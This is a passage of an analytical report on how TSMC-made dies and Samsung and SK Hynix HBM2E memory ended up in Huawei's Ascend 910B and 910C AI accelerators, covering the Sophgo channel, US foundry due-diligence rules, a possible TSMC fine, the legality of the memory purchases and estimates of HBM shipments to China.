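The penalty that Reuters reported the US was considering provides a partial check. US export law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, so a maximum fine of $1 billion would imply sales of $500 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* also treats the figure as an indication of how much Huawei had obtained. But Reuters wrote of "$1 billion or more" to settle the case, and regulators often settle for less than the maximum, in which case the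 sales would have been larger than $500 million.

### Why the order passed TSMC's checks

Two US rules restricted Sophgo's orders: the licence requirement for supplies to Huawei and the October 2022 limit on AI processors for any Chinese customer. The fastest 910B is above that limit, so Sophgo could not lawfully have received it from TSMC without a licence, even if it had kept every chip.

According to Moolenaar, before 2025 a Chinese company could simply lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its final user. TSMC similarly defends itself in its annual report, saying that it has limited sight of where its customers' chips end up and that the rules often depend on features a foundry "may not be able to verify independently". This is a fair point about performance. A foundry can estimate from a die's layout what it might do, but the clock speed and the number of active cores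 depend on the customer's later choices.

That explanation is less convincing for a die of about 665 mm², which is close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. Few products need a die this large on a 7 nm process, and AI accelerators are the best known of them. The public record does not show what TSMC asked Sophgo about the die or what Sophgo answered.

The difference between the two rules affects TSMC's liability. The Huawei rule depends on what the seller knew, and TechSpot described TSMC's part as apparently inadvertent. The processor limit depends mainly on what the chip can do and where it is going, so not knowing that Huawei was involved would be a much weaker defence under that rule. TSMC warned shareholders that it could be in violation if it shipped a customer's product without authorisation and the product turned out to be subject to controls.

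### What the three companies said

TSMC told Bloomberg that it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020". This can be true even though Huawei received TSMC dies, because TSMC's recorded buyer was Sophgo. TSMC also said it was not aware of being under investigation. Six months later, Reuters' sources described a Commerce Department inquiry that covered TSMC's work for Sophgo.

Huawei said in a statement that it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the US changed the foreign direct product rule in 2020, and that it "has never launched the 910B chip." If Sophgo placed the orders, Huawei could defend the wording of the first claim, but only by treating chips made to its own design as another company's production.

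Huawei held no launch event for the 910B, so the second statement may be literally correct, but the chip was on sale. Iflytek, a Chinese AI company, presented a server with the accelerator in August 2023, and the internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year, according to TrendForce figures cited by Bloomberg. In June 2024 Wang Tao, whom The Korea Times describes as a Huawei executive, told a forum that there was "not much difference" between the 910B and Nvidia's A100 in training large models. heise online wrote that no official documentation existed, but CSET had found the 910B in Huawei technical documents from October 2022. Huawei did not say in its reply whether the card TechInsights bought was genuine or where its die came from.

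Sophgo went further than the other two, denying in late October 2024 that it had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and saying it had given TSMC a report to prove it. This contradicts the account Reuters' sources gave. Either Sophgo supplied Huawei, knowingly or through yet another company, or TSMC matched the die to the wrong customer. A wrong match is unlikely because TSMC holds the design files, and reporting one to two governments would have been a serious mistake. Even if someone else diverted Sophgo's chips, that would not explain how a Huawei design got into its order.

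### When TSMC made the dies

Some accounts still treat the dies as old stock from before the US restrictions. Zuhair, of the technology site Wccftech, reported that TSMC had said it exported the chips before the restrictions took effect. TSMC's published statement gave the date it stopped supplying Huawei, but did not date the die in the 910B.

TSMC found the die among the orders of a company it was still supplying in October 2024, and according to Moolenaar's letter the deliveries took place in 2023 and 2024. A purchase before the cut-off would not explain this, because it would have been lawful, as it was for the laptop processor, and TSMC would have found the order under the name of Huawei's chip subsidiary. The idea of an earlier purchase may come from the laptop, whose TSMC processor did date from August 2020.

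The exact start date of the orders is less certain. Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis for his dates, and neither TSMC nor the Commerce Department has published a delivery schedule. heise online reported that Huawei had unofficially been selling 910B systems to large Chinese cloud companies since 2022. If both this and Moolenaar's dates are right, the dies in the first 910Bs must have come from somewhere other than the Sophgo orders, most likely SMIC. Alternatively, Sophgo may have begun ordering before 2023. The 2022 systems may have been only a few early samples, so the gap between the dates does not show that SMIC was producing the chip in volume.

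### The same die in the 910C

On 3 October 2025, a year after its 910B finding, TechInsights announced, this time on the record, that it had found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Moolenaar's letter conflates the two discoveries and dates both to October 2024, when only the 910B finding was public.

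TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. This is expected, since a 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package, and it means the second teardown did not reveal another secret design. It is also consistent with a supply that ended in 2024, because Huawei began mass production of the 910C in early 2025, a few months after TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, and the packaging plants could have used dies already in China.

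Identical dies do not prove that the supply ended, because a factory can keep making an old design for years. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report published five months later, included the phrase "TSMC Continued Production" in its subtitle. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but did not name them. That makes a second channel conceivable, but neither 910C teardown nor any company record yet provides evidence of one.

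### Did SMIC make any of them?

Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They did not say how many chips this covered, and a small sample could have missed dies made by SMIC. If SMIC had made a fifth of all Ascend dies, five packages picked at random would still have had about a one-in-three chance of containing only TSMC dies (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 packages, the chance would fall to about 1%.

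The same article says that SMIC can make the chip but that TSMC made "the vast majority" of the 910B and 910C processors, which leaves a minority for SMIC. In a later estimate summarised by The Decoder, SemiAnalysis describes Huawei as using its stored TSMC dies while also outsourcing production to SMIC, whose limited output had been holding Huawei back. Before the teardown, Bloomberg had also described SMIC as Huawei's manufacturing partner, citing the 2023 phone processor as its example.

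Public teardowns have so far identified only TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C. According to industry estimates, SMIC made some as well, but those estimates rest on assumptions about factory capacity and on unnamed contacts. The Kirin 9000s shows that SMIC has a working 7 nm process, so the lack of an identified SMIC die in these chips is not evidence that SMIC could not make one.

The opened samples may also overrepresent TSMC dies, because most published results date from 2024 and 2025, when those dies were plentiful. If Huawei has since used up its stored TSMC dies, a 910C packaged in 2026 would be more likely to contain SMIC silicon than the ones TechInsights opened. The finding that every die examined so far came from TSMC therefore describes the early supply reasonably well but is a poor guide to what Huawei ships now.

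### Sophgo and the new rules for foundries

The US government first acted against the channel in November 2024, when the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), Claims Journal's version of the Reuters story. It added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, a step Verdict linked directly to the TSMC chips in Huawei's processor. Sophgo has since needed a US licence for the supplies an advanced chip designer depends on. The listing did not affect dies that Huawei already had.

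On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a broader rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which set out new checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents it as a response to the sort of back door that the TSMC case had exposed.

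The rule requires a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process or below is a restricted AI processor that needs an export licence, unless the foundry can show otherwise. It can do so if the US has approved the chip's designer or the designer has applied for approval. It can also do so if it packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if an approved packaging company does the same.

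The Ascend die would have failed the transistor test, which multiplies the area of a die by the transistor density of the process. At the density that Ahmad and Wagner give for TSMC's N6, 665 mm² holds about 72 billion transistors, more than twice the limit, and the die would have failed even at half that density. The foundry knows both figures without asking its customer, so Sophgo could not have hidden the chip's size from TSMC, even if it misdescribed the chip's purpose or speed.

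For a time it was unclear whether the foundry checks were still required. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier measure on worldwide sales of AI chips that had introduced the licence requirement behind the checks. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers seeking approval to the end of the year, which suggested that it considered the checks still in force. Moolenaar feared that chipmakers might conclude that the checks had lapsed, particularly for designers based outside China, and in August 2026 he asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, to state that they had not. He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow them.

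Under rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC can no longer clear many Chinese customers' designs by checking the computing power and other characteristics itself, and needs a licence unless an exception applies, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two people familiar with TSMC's response told Reuters that it had halted affected orders at 16 nm and below. Those customers can generally still have 28 and 40 nm chips made, as long as the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

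TSMC's guidance to its staff also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the US, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A buyer like Sophgo would now face questions about its owners as well as its chips. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rules took effect, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Such access could be lawful, and it does not show that any of the chips went to Huawei.

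### The billion-dollar penalty

In the latest accounts of the case, the US had not announced a penalty against TSMC, although some pages treat one as settled. The $1 billion figure comes from an April 2025 Reuters story, which reported that TSMC could face a penalty of that size or more. Tom's Hardware noted that there had been no official action. In such cases the Commerce Department usually sends the company a proposed charging letter listing the dates and values of the alleged violations and how the fine was calculated, and the company has 30 days to respond. About a week after the Reuters story, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", presenting a possible penalty as decided. They also compared the fine with the $500 million they said TSMC had "profited", but that figure was their estimate of the wafers' price, not of the profit on them.

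No such fine followed in the next ten months. On 12 February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) described that settlement, with a US maker of chip equipment, as the agency's second-highest penalty ever. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023 for selling to Huawei, so a $1 billion fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest.

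TSMC's filings also suggest that it has not been fined. Its annual report for 2025 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding, while acknowledging the inquiries about the diverted chip. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), for the period to 30 June, include the same patent dispute, purchase agreements and bank guarantees among its contingent liabilities and commitments, but no export-control fine. Accounts are weaker evidence than the agency's ranking, because a company need not list a penalty that it considers unlikely or cannot estimate. But in August 2026 Moolenaar still referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty in a letter to the official who would impose it. The Reuters report on TSMC's new restrictions that November did not mention a fine either.

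The case could still end in a settlement, and a smaller one would fit past practice. Seagate paid $300 million over drives worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. The same proportion of $500 million would be around $135 million. Kessler took a severe line at his nomination hearing in February 2025, telling senators that reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". But TSMC reported the suspect chip to the authorities itself, and regulators normally count that in a company's favour.

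## The memory: Samsung and SK Hynix parts and when they could have been bought

Memory is harder to trace than the Ascend processor die, which TSMC could trace because it had made that die for one customer, Sophgo. Samsung and SK Hynix sell the same HBM stack to many buyers and can keep one generation on the market for years, so a laboratory can identify a stack's maker without learning when Huawei got it or from whom.

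### What TechInsights found

TechInsights announced the memory finding on 3 October 2025, in the same statement as its finding about the TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported that the 910C contained HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix, found in two different samples. *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, also mentions two separate samples, so one 910C seems to have held Samsung memory and another SK Hynix memory. Bloomberg added that it was unclear when and how Huawei had obtained the parts. Huawei did not respond to a request for comment made during a week-long holiday in China.

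The finding matches the chip's known specifications. A 910C has eight 16 GB stacks, each running at 400 GB/s. SK Hynix's HBM2E is a 16 GB stack of eight 16-gigabit dies that can reach 460 GB/s, so Huawei runs it about 13% below its top speed. Samsung also made a 16 GB HBM2E stack.

TechInsights had already studied Samsung's memory, and it advertises a report, *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, on a die taken from an Intel server processor, the Xeon CPU Max 9462. A laboratory can use such a report to compare the size, layout and markings of an unknown die with those of a known one. TechInsights has not said publicly whether the 910C contained the same Samsung die or another version of it. The version would help date the purchase, because Huawei could not have obtained in 2020 a die that Samsung introduced in, say, 2022.

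The public statement also leaves out how many 910Cs TechInsights opened (Bloomberg wrote only "multiple samples"), how many of the eight stacks in each it examined, which markings it read and whether it found a date. More than a year later, TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* still directs readers to the company's sales team and subscriber platform.

Two samples are also too few to tell much about how much memory each company supplied. Even if TechInsights had picked the two packages at random, finding one with each maker's memory would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the share of all 910Cs with Samsung memory. The samples were not random, and any others TechInsights opened may have contained memory from either company.

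There is no comparable public finding for the older 910B. TechInsights said in August 2025 that it had analysed the 910B's package and die the year before, but the published accounts of that work deal with the logic die. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites an unnamed industry insider who said that the 910B used HBM2E, without naming a maker. The best clue to the maker is an August 2024 Reuters story, carried in Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), in which one source said that Huawei was using Samsung HBM2E in its advanced Ascend chip. The source did not name the model, but it was probably the 910B, because the 910C had not yet entered mass production. This is hearsay, although the 910C teardown later confirmed that Huawei used Samsung HBM2E.

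### What the two makers said

SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it "ceased all transactions with Huawei after the restrictions were placed in 2020". Samsung said it did not have "any business relationships with entities outlined in the regulations". Both said they complied with US export rules, and neither disputed that the memory was its own. When the technology news site The Information reported on HBM smuggling into China in November 2026, both companies again said they followed the rules, and SK Hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*).

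SK Hynix's statement is more specific than Samsung's reply to Bloomberg because it rules out any direct sales after the restrictions. The Korea Times dates the end of SK Hynix's deliveries to autumn 2020. Samsung's reply covered only its current relationships, but in September 2023 a spokesperson had said that the company had never traded with Huawei after the 2020 sanctions. Daum's report of that denial also quotes the remark that it is "difficult to control the supply chain entirely".

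Both denials concern direct dealings with Huawei. They could be true even if the companies sold HBM2E to other Chinese firms that then passed it on, just as TSMC could truthfully say it had not supplied Huawei while its dies were reaching Huawei through Sophgo.

Samsung and SK Hynix also gave much less detail than TSMC, which told Bloomberg which die the 910C contained and that production of that die had stopped. SK Hynix had said more in 2023 about the Mate 60 Pro phone, telling The Asia Business Daily that it had reported the find to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 2025 replies, as Bloomberg quoted them, mention neither a report to the authorities nor an attempt to trace the stacks. But the memory makers may have been unable to trace them without a lot number or serial number from the opened chip.

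### The earliest and latest possible dates

Huawei must have received the memory after its maker began volume production and before a packaging plant sealed it into the 910C.

SK hynix (2020) announced on 2 July 2020 that it had begun full-scale mass production of HBM2E, ten months after presenting the new memory. In February 2020, Samsung said it expected to begin volume production of its HBM2E, sold as Flashbolt, in the first half of that year. Smith (2020), in *SK Hynix*, reported for the hardware site AnandTech on 2 July that Samsung had been the first to ship HBM2E. Samsung's volume production therefore probably started between February and the end of June. Both companies would have had engineering samples before volume production began, but not enough to equip a mass-produced accelerator.

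The latest possible date is less precise. TechInsights had finished its first analyses of a 910C by 25 August 2025, so that chip was complete some weeks earlier. Any other samples behind the October statement must have been complete before 3 October. Huawei began mass production of the 910C in early 2025, so the opened chips were probably assembled in the first half of that year, although early units could be somewhat older.

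These dates leave about five years in which Huawei could have received the memory, but it could have bought it directly and lawfully for only a small part of that time. US rules did not stop a Korean company from selling standard memory to Huawei until 17 August 2020, 46 days after SK Hynix's announcement. A transitional provision in BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) then allowed some deliveries for four more weeks.

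The provision treated goods differently depending on why the rule covered them. Foreign goods covered because they were a direct product of listed US technology or software could go to Huawei after 17 August only if they had already reached the dock or were on their way. Goods covered only because the factory used equipment derived from US technology could still ship until midnight on 14 September, as long as production had started before 17 August. The legal summary on JD Supra gives the same two conditions for these goods. BIS defines production broadly, from engineering to final testing, so stacks still unfinished on 17 August could qualify.

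Public records don't show which of the two conditions applied to SK Hynix's HBM2E, but under either one, direct sales without a licence had to end no later than 14 September. SK Hynix therefore had at most 74 days to make such a sale, about 4% of the time between the start of mass production and TechInsights' August 2025 announcement.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Start of HBM2E volume production | By 2 July 2020 | Between February and June 2020 |
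| Direct sales to Huawei need a licence | From 17 August 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
| Last day for goods already in production | 14 September 2020 | 14 September 2020 |
| Time for a direct sale without a licence | 46 to 74 days | About 7 weeks to 7 months |
| Latest assembly of the opened 910Cs | August to October 2025 | August to October 2025 |

SK Hynix may have started production a little before announcing it, which would add some days to the window. The window is still short for the amount of memory Huawei has used. The 300 or so CloudMatrix384 systems that Huawei had deployed by September 2025 would need about 920,000 stacks if each had its full 384 chips. Delivering all of them in 74 days would have taken more than 12,000 stacks a day from a production line that had only just started. A tenth of that, about 1,200 a day, would have been a large but possible first order. SK Hynix could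 have sold Huawei enough HBM2E in the summer of 2020 for some of the 910Cs now in use, but probably not for most.

Huawei had a reason to place such an order. Its engineers' slides from 2019 already showed a future processor with HBM2E, so the company knew which memory it would want before it lost access. It also had a few months' warning, since the US had tightened the rules in May 2020, and it was buying other chips heavily at the time. If the SK Hynix stack came from a direct purchase, Huawei would have had to buy it years before the processor's release and keep it for more than four years. Huawei kept the TSMC laptop processor for about three years, so it was capable of storing parts for a long time.

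### Why "HBM2E" cannot identify the route

The memory could have reached Huawei in three ways. Huawei could have bought it directly by mid-September 2020. Another Chinese company could have bought it before the end of 2024, when US controls on all HBM sales to China took effect, and passed it to Huawei. Or it could have entered China after that, despite the controls.

The discovery of HBM2E fits all three equally well. A 910C contains two 910B dies, which Huawei designed to work with HBM2E, so a packaging plant had to use HBM2E whatever its source. In terms of probability, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is likelier under one than under the other:

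odds after the finding = odds before the finding × P(finding | explanation A) / P(finding | explanation B)

Finding HBM2E in a 910C does little to show which explanation is right, because HBM2E would almost certainly be there under all of them. A stack of the newer HBM3 would have ruled out a direct purchase before the deadline, because neither Korean company had it in volume production in 2020.

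HBM2E was also available throughout the period. Intel used Samsung's version in the Xeon processor that TechInsights studied, which went on sale in early 2023. In August 2024 Reuters' sources said Chinese demand centred on HBM2E. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues described HBM2E entering China after the controls, attached to cheap processors that buyers could remove it from.

News reports often call the memory in the 910C "older-generation", which may suggest that Huawei bought it long ago. Journalists had similar trouble dating the SK Hynix memory in Huawei's phones in 2023. TechInsights had first seen that memory in a Lenovo phone from 2021, and Free Malaysia Today correctly reported that it had been available since at least then. The Asia Business Daily's *US Analysis Firm* took this to mean that SK Hynix had made Huawei's chips after 2021, and therefore after the supply ban. Tom's Hardware's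 *Huawei Allegedly Used Years-Old SK Hynix 'Ghost RAM' in Mate 60 Pro* (2023) concluded from the same finding that SK Hynix now seemed to be in the clear.

A part's first appearance in a product shows that its maker had started producing it by then, but not when any later unit was made. SK Hynix could have made the memory in Huawei's 2023 phones in 2020, 2021 or 2022. Likewise, HBM2E production started in 2020, but the stacks in the 910C may have been made later.

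Choosing between the explanations requires other evidence, and for Samsung's memory most of it points to purchases through other Chinese companies. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM for Western accelerators and sold it to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. TrendForce's summary of a March 2025 CSIS report says that Huawei may have bought much of its HBM stock from Samsung before December 2024, possibly through shell companies. The 2024 Reuters story also described Huawei and other Chinese companies stocking up on Samsung's HBM, but did not explain who placed Huawei's orders.

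These accounts support each other less strongly than their number suggests, because all depend on unnamed contacts in the same industry, some of whom may be the same people. None includes an invoice or shipping document that shows a Samsung stack passing from a named Chinese buyer to Huawei. Their agreement still makes an intermediary more likely than a direct purchase in 2020, when Samsung would have had at most about seven months to supply Huawei.

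The SK Hynix stack is more puzzling, because there is little in the same accounts about SK Hynix selling to China. Reuters' sources said it was concentrating on newer HBM for customers such as Nvidia, and the company had said its HBM was sold out for 2024 and almost sold out for 2025. Its HBM2E may have reached other Chinese chip designers in earlier years, or someone may have removed it from a foreign product. Some may also be left over from purchases in the summer of 2020. Huawei still obtained SK Hynix flash memory for its phones that was unveiled only in December 2020, so someone evidently resold SK Hynix parts despite the company's refusal to deal with Huawei.

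### Traces that could separate the explanations

A date, the physical condition of the stack and the maker's sales records could each narrow the choice.

| How Huawei got the memory | When the maker produced it | Condition of the stack | Buyer in the maker's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase by September 2020 | Up to September 2020 | New when Huawei received it | Huawei or its chip subsidiary HiSilicon |
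| Purchase by another Chinese company before the end of 2024, then transfer | Between 2020 and the end of 2024 | New when Huawei received it | Another Chinese company or a distributor |
| Entry after the controls | Any time from 2020 to 2025 | New, or with signs of removal from another package | Possibly a packaging firm or chip designer outside mainland China |

A late manufacturing date is the most useful of these traces. If the maker finished a stack after September 2020, Huawei cannot have bought it directly before the deadline. If the maker finished it in 2025, it must have entered China after the controls. An early date would help much less, because a stack from August 2020 could have gone straight to Huawei or spent four years in a distributor's warehouse.

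Combining the memory's date with the finished chip's assembly date narrows the period in which Huawei could have received the memory. Suppose a laboratory found a stack from week 15 of 2024 in a 910C assembled in week 6 of 2025. Huawei would have received the stack between mid-April 2024 and early February 2025, so it could not have bought it directly in 2020. The stack could have entered China after the controls only if it had arrived in roughly the first five weeks of 2025, so an earlier purchase through another company would be by far the likelier explanation.

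A laboratory might not have to cut the memory open to find its date. The industry standard for HBM gives each stack an electronic ID that includes its maker, year and week of manufacture, and serial number, and the logic die beside the memory can read it. In principle, someone with a working 910C and access to its lowest-level test functions could read the dates of all eight stacks. Huawei controls the software for those functions, so this is much easier for Huawei than for a foreign laboratory, but investigators could try it on chips they have acquired.

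Physical traces could show that a memory stack had been used in another product first. Stan describes workshops in China that heat packages until the solder softens and then lift off the memory, which cracks or warps many of the stacks. A teardown would be unlikely to find cracks, because broken stacks never get into a working 910C. A surviving stack would have subtler signs, such as solder that had melted more than once, remains of the original adhesive or slight warping.

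The composition of the solder might also help show whether a stack was removed from another package. Patel and colleagues believed that the packaging firms used a weak, low-temperature solder so that buyers could remove the memory easily. Such solders usually contain bismuth or indium, and a chemical analysis of the joints under the stack could find traces of either. But a careful workshop could clean the stack and replace the solder, so the absence of these traces would not prove that the stack was new. TechInsights examines packages in cross-section and may already know what solder is in the samples it opened.

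Signs that a stack had been removed from another device would not be enough to establish its whole route. It could have come from a decoy processor built to carry memory into China after the export controls, or from an ordinary scrapped accelerator. A 2025 date would make the decoy more likely.

Lot and serial numbers would be the best evidence of who bought the stack, because Samsung and SK Hynix could look them up in their records. The first buyer might be a distributor with hundreds of customers, and then investigators would need its records too. TSMC's files at least identified Sophgo, but even the first buyer of the HBM is still not publicly known.

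### Whether the purchases were legal

The US controls on HBM in December 2024 introduced a new restriction for most Chinese buyers, but Huawei had already been under one for more than four years. Many accounts of Huawei's memory stock still leave the impression that Huawei bought it legally because it did so before the 2024 controls. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, for example, says that Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled Samsung's chips in the month before the controls took effect, which groups Huawei with companies that were under different rules.

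CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that some US controls on particular users and uses already restricted HBM before December 2024, though not at a strategically significant level. These controls may have had little effect on how much memory reached China, but they applied to every stack that went to Huawei.

If Samsung had sold HBM2E to a Shenzhen distributor in 2023 and the distributor had resold it to Huawei, Samsung would have needed a US licence only if it knew that Huawei was behind the order. The distributor would have needed one in either case, because it knew who its customer was and the 2020 rule also covers transfers within a country. BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial.

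So Samsung's sale to the distributor could have been lawful, but the distributor's sale to Huawei would still have broken US rules. It would not have broken Chinese law, because China rejects the US claim to control goods already in China. The usual statement that Huawei bought the memory "before the ban" is true only of the ban on selling HBM to China as a whole.

If the intermediary was a shell company acting for Huawei, the legality of the first sale would also be in doubt, since Huawei would arguably have been the real buyer or end user. Samsung's liability would still depend on what it knew.

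A seller still could not protect itself by not asking. Under US export regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowledge, and that awareness is inferred when a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. During the consultation on the 2020 rule, companies asked how they could possibly look that deeply into their customers' supply chains. BIS referred them to this definition and to its guidance on knowing one's customers, so it expected them to make some effort.

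After Reuters published its story on 6 August 2024, Samsung had reason to suspect that some of its Chinese HBM2E sales were reaching Huawei. The story does not prove that Samsung knew where any particular shipment was going, and Samsung's customers may have lied. But if a company with no accelerator of its own placed a large HBM2E order, Samsung should have asked who would use the memory. Nothing published so far shows which customers placed the orders in late 2024 or what Samsung asked them.

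Huawei could have bought memory legally after September 2020 if BIS had granted the seller a licence. The agency reviewed some Huawei applications case by case, but only for goods that could support nothing more advanced than 4G telecommunications. Memory for an AI processor does not easily fit that description. Neither maker has mentioned a licence, and SK Hynix says it ended all transactions with Huawei, which would rule out a licensed sale by the company.

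Huawei is even less likely to have legally bought memory that entered China after the controls. Exporting stacks attached to a weak processor could look lawful on paper, but the 2020 rule still applied when a workshop removed the memory and sold it to Huawei.

In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies that certain Chinese AI processors, including the 910C, were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in goods that one knows to be connected with a violation, so even a company that only uses an Ascend chip risks enforcement action. The guidance concerns the processors as a whole and came almost five months before TechInsights announced its memory findings, so it is not a ruling that Huawei obtained the Samsung or SK Hynix stacks illegally. BIS could issue the warning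 on the basis of the TSMC dies alone.

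## Trade figures and insiders' accounts of how the memory reached China

Nothing inside a 910C shows who bought its memory, so claims about how it reached China rest on other evidence. Analysts have estimated how many stacks Samsung shipped to China and drawn conclusions from the revenue of companies that handle Samsung's memory. Journalists have interviewed people who say they took part in the trade. The shipment estimates mostly concern memory that entered China before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, while the revenue figures and interviews concern memory that entered afterwards.

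### The estimate of 13 million stacks

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. They estimated that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in December 2024, in the four weeks between the announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. The other 1.6 million came from other suppliers and by other routes. If these figures are right, more than half of China's foreign HBM arrived in a single month, and SK Hynix supplied at most about one stack in eight.

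Patel and colleagues had already used the 13 million total in April 2025, before the breakdown appeared, but for the memory that Huawei alone had stockpiled "before any HBM bans". By September the same figure referred to all of China. AI Frontiers reached the same total in February 2026, with a different breakdown.

| Account | Samsung, before December 2024 | Samsung, December 2024 | Other suppliers and routes | Who received the memory |
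|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown | Huawei |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 4.4 million (by subtraction) | 7 million | 1.6 million | China |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 6 million | 7 million | None given | Huawei and Baidu (6 million); Huawei and other Chinese companies (7 million) |

These three figures probably come from one estimate. AI Frontiers relies on SemiAnalysis elsewhere in its article, and it may have subtracted the 7 million from the SemiAnalysis total and attributed the rest to Samsung. That leaves none from SK Hynix, although TechInsights found SK Hynix memory in a 910C. If Baidu and other companies that design their own AI chips received some of the memory, Huawei's stock was smaller than the April article suggested.

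Patel and colleagues do not say where the shipment figures come from. They credit their charts to SemiAnalysis itself and, in one case, to company reports. SemiAnalysis has contacts throughout the industry, so the figures may come from someone who saw Samsung's orders, but they could also be a model's output. The dates are also imprecise. Patel and colleagues place 7 million stacks in the one-month gap, then say Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", which also includes October and November 2024, outside the gap. They also describe the controls as covering memory "more advanced than HBM2E". The rule covers HBM2E too; otherwise, Samsung's HBM2E customers would have had no deadline to beat.

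Samsung could have shipped 7 million stacks in a month only if it had most of them ready. At eight DRAM dies each, the stacks contain 56 million dies. A standard wafer holds roughly 600 dies of 100 mm², about the size of an HBM die, so Samsung would have needed more than 90,000 wafers even if none of the dies were faulty. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, at a little over 250,000 wafers a month for all its products. DRAM wafers also take months to get through a factory, so Samsung must have started most of these well before December. It had time, since according to AI Frontiers the US government had signaled for nine months that HBM controls were coming. A large stock is also plausible because Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers.

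### What Korean export statistics could add

South Korea's customs service publishes monthly exports by product and destination, so its figures are the obvious way to check such an estimate. Neither Patel and colleagues nor AI Frontiers makes that comparison. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $140 each. If that is right, Korean memory exports to mainland China and Hong Kong should have risen by about $1 billion in December 2024 and fallen back in January.

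If there was no such jump in December, that would be strong evidence against the 7 million figure, unless the stacks went through a third country. A jump would be weaker evidence for the figure, because the international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, covers both HBM and ordinary memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix both move large quantities of ordinary memory between their Korean and Chinese factories. Chinese buyers who feared wider controls may also have stocked up on other kinds of memory in the same weeks.

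The same statistics are harder to use after 31 December 2024. If a Korean maker sends stacks to a packaging plant in Taiwan, the Korean figures record a memory export to Taiwan. If the finished packages then go to China, customs officers in China or Hong Kong record a processor import. Korean memory exports to China would therefore fall whether the controls had worked or the trade had moved. The value of the processors would be a better indicator, because a weak processor packaged with HBM costs far more than the same processor alone. If an exporter declared the lower value, its company accounts would not match the customs forms.

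### Why a processor could carry memory past the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed its December 2024 controls on separately sold HBM stacks at Chinese companies that put imported memory beside AI processors of their own design. Memory already joined to another company's processor must have looked much less useful for that purpose, and the agency had controlled finished processors by their performance since October 2022. Controlling every package that contained HBM would also have caught products that had little to do with AI. The agency wrote that it had calibrated its controls to avoid "significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", which probably explains why it left these packages to the processor rules.

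TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* gives the wording of the export control on HBM. A technical note excludes chips that combine HBM and logic in one package, which exporters classify by processing performance instead. The exclusion applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". It also does not cover a stack whose only attached logic die is a control interface for the memory. Every HBM stack already sits on a small logic die of this kind, so without this limit no stack would be controlled.

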